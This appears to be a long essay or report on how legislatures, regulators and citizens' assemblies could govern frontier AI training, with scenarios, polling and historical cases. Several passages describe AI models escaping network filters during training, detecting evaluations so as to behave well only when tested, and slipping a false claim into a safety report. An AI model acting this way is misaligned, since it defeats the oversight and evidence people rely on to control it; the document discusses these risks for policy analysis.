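Congress sometimes acts faster. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that senators introduced a bill on building permits and the energy costs of data centres in September, and that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it. The firm also counted more than 40 local ballot measures restricting data centres that voters passed that month. Electricity costs are an easier subject than catastrophic risk because voters see them on a bill every month. States may also act faster than Washington. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats won full control of six more state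 governments in November.

### Authorising slowly and acting fast

Firefighters can break down a door without asking parliament because a law already allows it. Elected bodies could handle AI the same way, by taking time to decide in advance what should happen in an emergency and authorizing someone else to act quickly when one occurs. Such laws can use several mechanisms, each with a different weakness.

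A legislature can fix a threshold in advance. The Sanders and Casar bills would pause the training of systems above 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process exists, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A company knows how much computing power it plans to use, so it can tell before it starts whether the rule applies. But the threshold may be in the wrong place. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, quotes Amodei's warning that it is easy to make rules about the wrong things when a technology moves quickly. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would address this by requiring the department to update its definitions every year, though officials rather than Congress would then decide whom the law covers.

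An automatic trigger goes further, because nobody has to decide anything on the day. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020, without any official having to judge whether the fall was justified. A similar rule for AI could suspend any run in which a model reached the internet without permission. But unlike a share index, a model's logs are visible only to the company, so the trigger would work only if companies faced severe penalties for hiding an event or if outsiders could read the logs. A false alarm would also cost far more than a 15-minute halt in trading.

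Temporary orders let an official act first and seek a legislature's approval later. The best-known American example is the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must withdraw the forces after 60 days unless Congress votes to approve their use, with up to 30 more days to get them out safely.

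Presidents have found ways round the 60-day limit. In 2011 American forces were still taking part in air strikes on Libya after it expired. The Obama administration said the operation did not amount to "hostilities", and a judge dismissed a lawsuit by ten members of Congress because they had no standing. A time limit on an order halting an AI company's training would probably be easier to enforce, since the company would have a strong incentive to restart as soon as the order lapsed and could afford to go to court if officials objected.

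A more important difference is that the War Powers Resolution requires Congress to approve the dangerous act, so if Congress is divided, the fighting must end. If a law said that an order to halt a training run lapsed unless Congress approved it, the run would resume if Congress was divided. Someone who fears a catastrophe more than a delay should instead want the law to require Congress's approval for restarting the run.

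Expiry dates can apply to whole laws as well as to single orders. Frazier wants them in AI statutes, together with requirements to collect data on whether the law works, because he thinks many state AI laws regulate with little evidence. The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens when the law lapses. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes a House draft, published in June, that would have stopped states from regulating how AI models are developed. The ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress did nothing, states would regain their power to regulate, whereas letting a safety law expire would remove regulation.

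### One run under two default rules

A default rule decides what happens when nobody makes a decision. Under "go unless stopped", training proceeds until an authority intervenes, while under "stop unless approved", it waits for permission. The president's executive order of June 2026 leaves "go unless stopped" in place, since it rejects mandatory licensing. Akin Gump notes that the order also cut the government's early access to finished models to 30 days, from 90 in earlier drafts.

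Suppose a company wants to start a 90-day training run. A regulator needs 60 days to review the plan and 30 days to investigate any incident. Thirty days into training, the model gets past a network filter and contacts an outside server. The company reports this within three days. The regulator can order a 45-day halt, which lapses unless the legislature ratifies it, and the legislature does not vote in time.

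| Day | Go unless stopped | Stop unless approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company notifies the regulator and starts training | Company applies and waits |
| 30 | Model gets past the filter; training continues | Nothing to escape yet |
| 33 | Company reports; investigation begins | Waiting |
| 60 | Investigation continues, and so does training | Regulator approves, on condition that any escape suspends the permit; training starts |
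| 63 | Regulator orders a halt | Training |
| 90 | Halted | Model gets past the filter; training stops the same day |
| 108 | Order lapses and training resumes, with or without a repair | Halted; investigation continues |
| 120 | Training | Regulator accepts the repair; training resumes |
| 135 | Run finishes | Training |
| 180 | | Run finishes |

Under "go unless stopped", the model trained for 33 days after its first escape, and the public bore the risk. Under "stop unless approved", it did not train for a single day after the escape, but the run finished 45 days later. The delay hurt the company and anyone who would have benefited from the model sooner.

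Those who gain from a delay may try to lengthen it. A company that is already training its model has little reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly. If the company had to wait for permission, it would send a complete file on the first day, but its competitors and opponents might raise objections just to prolong the wait.

Most runs may never go wrong. If 19 in 20 were harmless, "stop unless approved" would make 19 companies wait 60 days each unnecessarily, or 1,140 days in all, to prevent 33 days of danger in the remaining run. That delay would be well justified if the damage could be permanent, but not if it were a hacked website that someone could repair in a week.

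American drug law mixes the two rules. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it submits its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. A similar rule for AI could give regulators 30 days, or a quarter of a doubling time, to review any run above the threshold before it starts, and require explicit approval only for the few runs that follow an escape or a large jump in computing power. But an understaffed agency would let the 30 days pass without reading the file.

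Under the kill-switch bill, an order would have no expiry date and would stay in force if the department did nothing. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days to go to court. By contrast, an emergency order under the FRONTIER bill lapses by itself. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office adds that each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and that the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them, so a company that repaired its model early would not have to wait out the full term.

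The kill-switch bill would not have helped with the breach that made it famous. It covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others, whereas the Hugging Face attack began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Its emergency power also applies only after an incident has occurred, which is too late if the first failure is irreversible.

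### Whether emergency powers end

Critics of emergency powers worry that governments keep them. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends each declared emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed many of them routinely. More than 45 years after Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, they were still renewing it. The act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but after *Chadha* Congress had to amend it to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Donald Trump vetoed such a resolution in 2019 to keep his emergency on the Mexican border in force.

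Some emergency powers do end. The Treasury's authority to buy bank assets under the 2008 rescue expired in October 2010. A power to collect business records, which Congress granted after the September 2001 attacks, lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on renewing it. In both cases, the officials using the power could not extend it indefinitely by themselves.

By that test, the FRONTIER bill's emergency power could last, since the Secretary of Commerce could keep renewing an order without any vote in Congress. Every company would know the Secretary could keep it shut down for decades and would adjust its politics accordingly, which is a greater danger than one company actually staying shut down that long.

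But a strict time limit can also end a justified halt, since a model that is dangerous on day 1 may be just as dangerous on day 90. One answer is to let an independent court or a legislature extend the order, with a heavier burden of proof on the government each time. If the company had still not repaired the fault, the government could easily meet that burden.

### Whether rivals abroad make a pause self-defeating

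Many people who accept all this still oppose any pause because China would not observe it. Amodei once told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology policy, that it was "absolutely correct" to argue that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. He still opposes a pause partly for that reason. In his June essay, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

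The comparison implies that the lead matters most when it is measured in years. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are 12 months ahead and that Chinese companies keep working at full speed. A 45-day order against one company would reduce that company's lead by an eighth, but the country's lead would not shrink if another American company were level with it. A nine-month national pause would reduce the lead by three quarters, and a pause as long as the EU took to pass its AI Act would erase it. A company that waited 60 days for approval of each of four successive runs would lose eight months, unless it applied while it was still preparing each run.

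The size of the real lead is disputed. Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier models. The technology writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. A lead in computing power should last longer than a lead in ideas, since ideas spread easily and chip factories take years to build. Chinese companies may also learn partly from American models. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to stop them from copying frontier models without permission. To the extent that they do copy, an American pause would slow them too.

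On the other hand, if AI is starting to improve itself, a lead of a few weeks might widen into one of years, so even a short halt could mean falling years behind. That possibility strengthens the race argument, but it also strengthens the case for checking a run before it starts, because a mistake would compound too.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a small advantage in one model would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter, and why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant. Without that control, winning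 the race would give America little advantage over China.

The race argument is also weaker against milder rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the best-known AI safety bills mostly require large companies to disclose information, such as the rules their models follow. Publishing a document takes a few people a few weeks. This defence does not extend to a licence that delays every large training run.

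Some writers think the United States and China would both gain from slowing down together. Continuations, a blog, argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can already do, so AI companies are spending more and more on a race with shrinking returns. It also argues that a slowdown would give China time to build up demand at home and the United States time to fix its energy problems. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that preparing for a hostile China may create one, since each side tends to read the other's defences as aggression.

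Neither government was ready for that in September. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony. For now, any American halt would probably be unilateral. The United States can tolerate that for a few weeks while one company repairs one model, but not for the years a treaty might take to write.

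## Can people without technical training decide well?

Acting in time is only useful if the people with the power to act decide well. Many supporters of leaving AI scaling to specialists doubt that legislators or citizens chosen by lottery could decide well, because few legislators or ordinary citizens could read a safety report without help. The best-known reply is Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about how groups vote.

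### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

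For an odd number of voters n, that chance is the sum of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k voters are right. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time will all be right 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the time, and exactly two of them will be right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%, of the time. Their majority is therefore right about 90% of the time. For 101 citizens who are each right only 55% of the time, the same sum gives about 84%. About 160 such citizens would do as well as the three experts.

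The result depends heavily on the assumption that voters' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee this, because voters who cannot copy one another may still have relied on the same misleading witness.

Suppose a company's safety file is sound in four cases out of five. When it is sound, a citizen who studies it judges correctly 60% of the time and an expert 90%. In the fifth case, a hidden flaw misleads readers, so citizens are right 35% of the time and experts 40%. Overall, a citizen is right 55% of the time and an expert 80%, but majority votes in either group are less reliable than they would be if people erred independently, because the flaw misleads most voters at once.

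| Group | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if all rely on the same file |
|---|---|---|
| 3 experts | 90% | 85% |
| 101 experts | Over 99% | 80% |
| 101 citizens | 84% | 78% |
| 10,001 citizens | Over 99% | 80% |

The large groups are right only 80% of the time, which is how often the file is sound. A panel of 101 experts does slightly worse than a panel of three, because it is almost certain to follow a misleading file. A second set of tests, run by people who did not rely on the company's tests, would therefore help either group more than adding members would.

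By the same theorem, if each citizen is right only 45% of the time, a majority vote of 101 citizens is right only 16% of the time. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' mistakes about economics tend to lean the same way. If their mistakes about AI did too, adding voters would make the wrong answer more likely.

Adding citizens who do better than a coin toss can still make a group of experts less accurate. If two citizens who are right 55% of the time joined the three experts, the majority would be right about 85% of the time instead of 90%. This is a good argument for a small expert panel when somebody knows who the reliable experts are. In AI, the specialists disagree too widely for anyone to be sure who they are.

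Étienne Klein, a French physicist and philosopher, objects that evidence, not voting, settles scientific truth. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, uses his argument to set out the case for expert leadership. Defenders of Condorcet's jury theorem can agree with Klein, because they treat votes as a way of finding a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. The question of whether a model will escape from its test environment has such an answer. But there is no agreed answer on how much risk to accept, and so no way to judge who is right, which means the theorem gives experts no advantage on that question.

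### Four decisions about feared technologies

The theorem does not establish whether ordinary people judge a new technology better than a coin toss. Past decisions provide a little evidence. In the 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different species, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and spread disease. Several European countries were also arguing over nuclear power that decade.

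| Decision | Who decided | Time taken | Outcome | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, California, 1975 | About 140 people, nearly all scientists | 7 months from the call for a pause | Resume most gene research under safety precautions; put off the riskiest experiments | No known harm to the public; officials relaxed the rules from 1979 |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | A board of residents, then the city council | 7 months | Allow the research, with extra local safeguards | No known harm to the public; the city became a centre of biotechnology |
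| Austria, 1978 | Voters, by 50.5% to 49.5% | About 4 months from the decision to hold a vote | Never start the finished Zwentendorf reactor | Still popular; a coal plant went up nearby |
| Sweden, 1980 | Voters, choosing from three options | About a year from the accident that prompted it | Finish 12 reactors, then phase them out | Parliament reversed the policy in 2010; six reactors still run |

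In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and the researchers did. At the Asilomar conference the following February, participants matched the precautions for each kind of experiment to its estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, based its 1976 guidelines on their work. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private.

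Cambridge repeated the exercise with people who had no stake in the research. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for gene experiments, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, loudly opposed it. The city council imposed a moratorium in July 1976, and the city appointed a board whose members included a nurse, a nun who worked in a hospital, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. Over several months the board spent about 100 hours on the subject, questioning scientists from both sides and staging a mock trial in which the two sides argued before it.

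In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the national guidelines, with additions such as health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee safety. The council made these recommendations law in February. The board took no longer than the scientists had and reached much the same conclusion, although many scientists had expected fear to sway it. Its members had plenty of time, a narrow question and witnesses who disagreed. They also knew that the council might act on their advice.

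The referendums had few of these advantages. Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, suggested that he might resign if voters rejected Zwentendorf, which gave his opponents a reason to vote against a reactor they might otherwise have accepted. He lost by about 30,000 votes, stayed in office and won a larger majority the next year. German reactors of the same design ran for decades without a major accident. But the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 made most Austrians glad of the result, and Austria later wrote its ban on nuclear power into the constitution.

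Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power a year after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. None of the three options on the ballot would have kept nuclear power permanently. Two of them, which together won 58% of the vote, would first have let the number of working reactors rise from six to twelve. Parliament interpreted the result as an instruction to close all the reactors by 2010, but by that year only two had closed, and it voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. A government that sets the options can decide much of a referendum's outcome beforehand, and a later parliament can reverse what the voters decided.

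If the Austrians and Swedes made a mistake, they were too cautious, and they could partly correct it. Sweden changed its mind, though it could not reopen the reactors it had closed. Caution also harmed people, because the coal plant that replaced Zwentendorf polluted the air. None of the four decisions shows how lay people handle a risk where a mistaken yes would be permanent. The closest is gene research, where scientists and residents both said yes and nothing terrible followed. That is reassuring about their judgement, but they might also have been lucky. Judges dismissed the collider cases without weighing the physics, so those cases don't show how well untrained people assess such a risk.

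### What happened when citizens studied AI

Several organisations have asked groups of citizens about AI since 2024. The best-documented example is an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. According to the centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers invited 7,000 randomly chosen residents to complete a questionnaire. Of those invited, 734 replied and 177 offered to take part for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political views.

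The weighting helped reduce the share of people with a university-level education from 49% among the volunteers to 37.5% in the final group, compared with 44% of everyone who replied. But only about 2.5% of the people invited volunteered, and weighting cannot correct for whatever else makes someone willing to spend two weekends discussing AI.

Members spent the first weekend hearing from experts and two members of the Swiss parliament, then chose five topics and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by people. They also wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and asked for limits on AI systems that make decisions on their own. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that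 AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the 20 proposals addressed whether anyone should train a more powerful system.

By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average, a statistically significant change. The published results include no test of what they had learned, and the organisers had no comparison group that skipped the assembly. The main lecturer also came from the AI centre that ran and partly paid for the event. Members rated the centre's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, which is good evidence that they felt fairly treated, but people given a one-sided briefing might not notice.

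A study by Sveinung Arnesen, Troy Saghaug Broderstad and colleagues gives stronger evidence on this point. They used a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. The *Science and Technology* page of Stanford's centre for research on democracy (CDDRL) reports that participants who learned more about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of them. The study also surveyed a control group, which makes it much less likely that outside events caused the change.

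Both results suggest that informed people become somewhat warmer towards AI, which should worry anyone who expects an assembly to ban it or counts on one to stop a dangerous training run. Neither result shows that people accept a higher risk of catastrophe as they learn more. Coming to trust an algorithm that helps allocate public services doesn't teach someone whether a half-trained model might escape.

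The larger American exercises also concerned how people use AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, in a forum run with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical and financial uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent took it.

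This is a conditional yes, like the Cambridge board's, and it suggests that people who study a technology look for conditions under which they could accept it. But the organisers had asked how companies should develop and deploy agents, a question more likely to elicit conditions than a refusal.

Two other events looked at AI more broadly. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public, which was more a gathering of interested parties than a sample of the population. They made recommendations on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that a panel of about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations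 on democratic life after three sessions in three months. AI was one of many topics, so members had much less time for it than the Cambridge board had for gene research. The worldwide assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would have to answer a harder question than any of these groups faced.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change during such discussions, reports that groups moved towards the positions that members had voiced support for, and moved further when speakers justified them well. Whether an argument was new made no such difference. It is encouraging that reasons count for more than repetition, but a well-argued mistake would also spread, and a warning would gain no extra influence from being new. If every expert witness shared a false assumption about a model, discussion would probably not expose it.

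Members can also resent how expert witnesses influence them. France's climate convention brought together 150 citizens, who produced 149 proposals over seven sessions. Ter-Minassian reports that some members thought the experts were steering them, particularly when the advice conflicted with what members wanted. Activists also lobbied members near the venue. An assembly that could delay a training run worth billions of dollars should expect much heavier lobbying, probably with better-paid experts.

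These exercises show that ordinary people can learn about AI and produce sensible proposals, but none of them measured whether members' judgements were correct. A more direct test would give citizens and specialists the evidence a company had before releasing an older model, with the names removed. Each group would predict whether the model would cause a serious incident, and the organisers could compare the predictions with what happened.

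### Whether anyone can check the evidence

A deeper objection is that lay people cannot oversee AI scaling because they cannot tell a good safety argument from a bad one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) starts from the premise behind this objection, that "oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee."

Untrained people can sometimes judge about as well as a specialized tool. American courts have used a statistical tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Rost cites research that found it at most marginally more accurate than untrained volunteers. The tool was hard to challenge because its maker kept it secret, which disclosure could have fixed. But predicting reoffending is hard for everyone, so the result reflects the tool's limits as well as the volunteers' ability. Frontier models are much harder to judge, and publishing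 their internal numbers would help neither untrained people nor most specialists.

People also rely every day on experts whose reasoning they cannot evaluate. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. They can judge it by its record without understanding its reasoning, as airline passengers do with pilots. Rost notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that this works only while people can still assess the record. A system more capable than any before it has no record to assess, so experts lack this evidence as much as other citizens do.

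The gap between experts and citizens matters less if both are much less capable than the AI system they are judging. Rost argues that such overseers cannot independently evaluate the system, and this applies to a machine learning professor as well as a nurse. AI systems already produce some of the evidence used in oversight, as they did in METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack.

Experts would still have some advantage in checking a report written by an AI system, but the advantage would be much smaller against deception than against carelessness. Suppose the report contains 1,000 claims and an expert has time to check 50, chosen at random, while a citizen without help would check none. If 20 of the claims are careless mistakes, the expert has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. If the only false claim is the one the whole safety case depends on, the chance is 5%. A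 good expert would do better than chance by looking first at the claims that matter most, but a deceptive system could anticipate that.

Testing the model directly doesn't remove the difficulty. Rost cites a study in which frontier models could tell with up to 80% accuracy when they were being evaluated, and such a model could behave well only during tests. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Every expert on a panel would then have the same misleading file, as in the jury example, and AI systems used to interpret it could add a shared error. Using systems from rival developers could reduce that risk, provided that similar training had not given them the same blind spots.

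Rost contrasts this with nuclear inspections. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and detect traces of nuclear material without being cleverer than the people they inspect. Some similar checks are possible for AI. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, measure their electricity use and see whether a computer is connected to the internet. Citizens could understand a rule based on such facts as easily as experts could. But these facts reveal little about what a model can do, so the rule would stop some harmless runs and miss dangerous models that needed little computing power.

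Rost's evidence that oversight fails as AI becomes more capable is weaker than his theory. He compared six arrangements, including American regulation of medical AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and AI companies' voluntary commitments, and assigned every rating himself. The American drug and device regulator did well on accountability, partly because its reviewers can still assess the mostly narrow systems they approve. The British institute failed on the power to correct or stop a system because it has no legal power to compel companies. He acknowledges that his sample cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The ratings support giving inspectors legal powers at least as much as they support the idea that nobody can inspect AI.

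If specialists lost the ability to evaluate a model reliably, someone would still have to decide whether training could continue. That is a choice about acceptable risk, and citizens could make it in advance. For example, they could require a halt whenever independent evaluators report that they can no longer tell whether a model is behaving well only because it is being tested. Citizens would still depend on the evaluators to recognise and admit that they had lost this ability, which would be difficult for anyone whose job was to certify models.

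## Which arrangements does the public trust?

People who cannot judge an AI model could still decide in advance under what conditions its training must stop, but pollsters have rarely asked them to. Surveys in 2025 and 2026 mostly asked whether AI is moving too fast, whether it needs rules and who should make them, and most covered only the United States.

### How fast, and at what price

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February 2026, while 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 65% and 1% around the start of June, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found 64% and 8% in a survey of 2,140 adults in late September. The majority barely changed after the Hugging Face attack became public in July. The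 attack may have made worried people more worried, but this question doesn't measure how worried people are.

Most people also choose safety when a question sets it against speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Mentioning China makes little difference. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found that 8 in 10 of 1,001 registered voters favoured a careful approach over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

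None of these questions specified how much slower AI would develop. Gallup's 80% would include both people willing to wait a month for a safer model and people willing to wait ten years. Gallup also did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. In the same survey, 79% of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Whether most voters prefer a policy can depend on the alternative they are offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe won by 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost by 21% to 66% against mandatory safety standards. Campaigners on either side could therefore quote one of these results to claim that most voters want a ban or that few do.

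The wording helped the standards option, which was described as preventing AI from escaping human control or being used to make biological weapons, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for illegal activity. The respondents also came from opt-in panels, which represent the population less reliably than random samples. Still, the drop from 63% to 21% shows that many supporters of a ban see it as better than nothing but not their first choice.

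That question and one other in the same survey come closest to the scaling decision. In the other, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. People tend to agree with statements put to them, so this figure probably overstates support.

Most of the other questions about safety checks concern release. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of 1,690 adults supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system, and 89% wanted independent review before deployment. Some respondents may not know that a model can cause damage during training.

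No survey cited here asked people the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. An October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 33% of adults see a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. Respondents might have had probabilities as different as 1% and 50% in mind.

### Who should decide

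| Survey | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, US adults, 2025 | Who should test AI for safety before release (several answers allowed) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Balara, US registered voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, nobody about 10% |
| Verasight, US adults, June 2026 | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree about safety | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
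| AI Policy Institute, US likely voters, June 2026 | Whether government or companies should lead on safety standards | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |

The tech industry came first in Balara's survey only because support for government was split among three options. Together, the states, Congress and the president received 61%, close to the 62% who chose government in the AI Policy Institute's survey. In Georgia, nearly 7 in 10 likely voters, including 61% of Republicans, wanted the federal government to do more rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026).

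Independent experts were the most popular choice in the table, but only as testers. Respondents could not choose experts or a citizens' assembly to make the final decision. The 72% is therefore good evidence that people want outside testing, but not that they support an expert body with a veto over training.

People may want the government to decide without trusting it to decide well. In an early 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. In the ABC poll, two thirds thought the government was doing too little, yet 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. These answers are consistent, because someone who expects the government to regulate badly may still prefer that to letting a company judge its own safety.

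Trust in a regulator may also depend on who runs the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do. Much of that shift is probably due to having a Republican president. Since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies, so an AI regulator could lose one party's trust and gain the other's whenever the presidency changes parties.

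People may also trust a body for one job and not another. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 American survey in which people trusted the military and university researchers most to develop AI, and trusted government institutions less than technology companies. This is consistent with the later support for government regulation, because building a system and policing it require different abilities. *Conditional Values* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should not treat trust in companies, regulators and scientific experts as interchangeable.

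### Experiments that change who decides

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of proposals that differed in several randomly chosen features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally.

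Proposals aimed at safety were about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than proposals aimed at innovation. Government authority and international rules each raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by only about 3 points. People cared much more about the purpose of the rules than about who made them.

The average preference for government authority was small, and preferences differed between countries. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was weakest in the two countries that matter most for a shared slowdown. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules.

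The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the experiment did not test decisions about training. Preferences varied somewhat by subject. Respondents favoured government over firms in policing and war but not in the workplace, and wanted international rules most for war. If people thought of a dangerous training run as more like a weapon than an office tool, their support for government and international control might be stronger than the averages across the three subjects.

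Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else, and a stronger preference for government over firms. An expert agency would recruit mostly from this group, so its staff might accept more risk than the public would, even if they were honest and free from industry influence.

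In research outside AI, the political scientist Eri Bertsou found that Europeans were more willing to let independent experts design and carry out policy than to let them make the final decision. This fits the popularity of independent testers, though Bertsou's respondents were not considering an irreversible risk.

Other experiments measure whether people accept a decision after learning what it is. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, 2019) used both invented scenarios and real decisions. It found that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the result they wanted mattered far more. A better procedure may therefore not reconcile the losers to a decision about AI. For example, a parent who thinks a training run could kill their children is unlikely to accept it because 100 randomly chosen citizens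 approved it.

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), a Belgian survey experiment by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, found that an assembly's effect on political support among people who did not take part depended on whether politicians adopted its recommendations, and that ignoring them could reduce support. A company that consulted the public about AI and then ignored the answer could likewise end up less trusted than one that never asked. Governments and companies therefore have reason to settle what they must do with an assembly's recommendations before it meets.

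Pow, van Dijk and Marien found in 2020 that people who saw an assembly's members as similar to themselves were more likely to consider it legitimate. That gives some support to choosing members by lottery. It does not answer Lafont's objection that members' views change as they learn, since people outside the assembly can feel represented by a member who no longer shares their views.

### A trusted body can be wrong

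The experiments measure perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people believe a body has the right to decide. Max Weber made this kind of belief central to his account of why people obey authority. Philosophers usually ask about normative legitimacy, or whether the body really has that right. Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", is normative, so polling cannot settle it. A company could become popular through free products and good advertising without gaining any right to endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

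Trust in a body is not evidence that it is competent. Aviation authorities around the world relied on the Federal Aviation Administration's judgement of the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. A decision can also be legitimate even if many people reject it. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not segregate public schools by race, and most white Southerners opposed the ruling.

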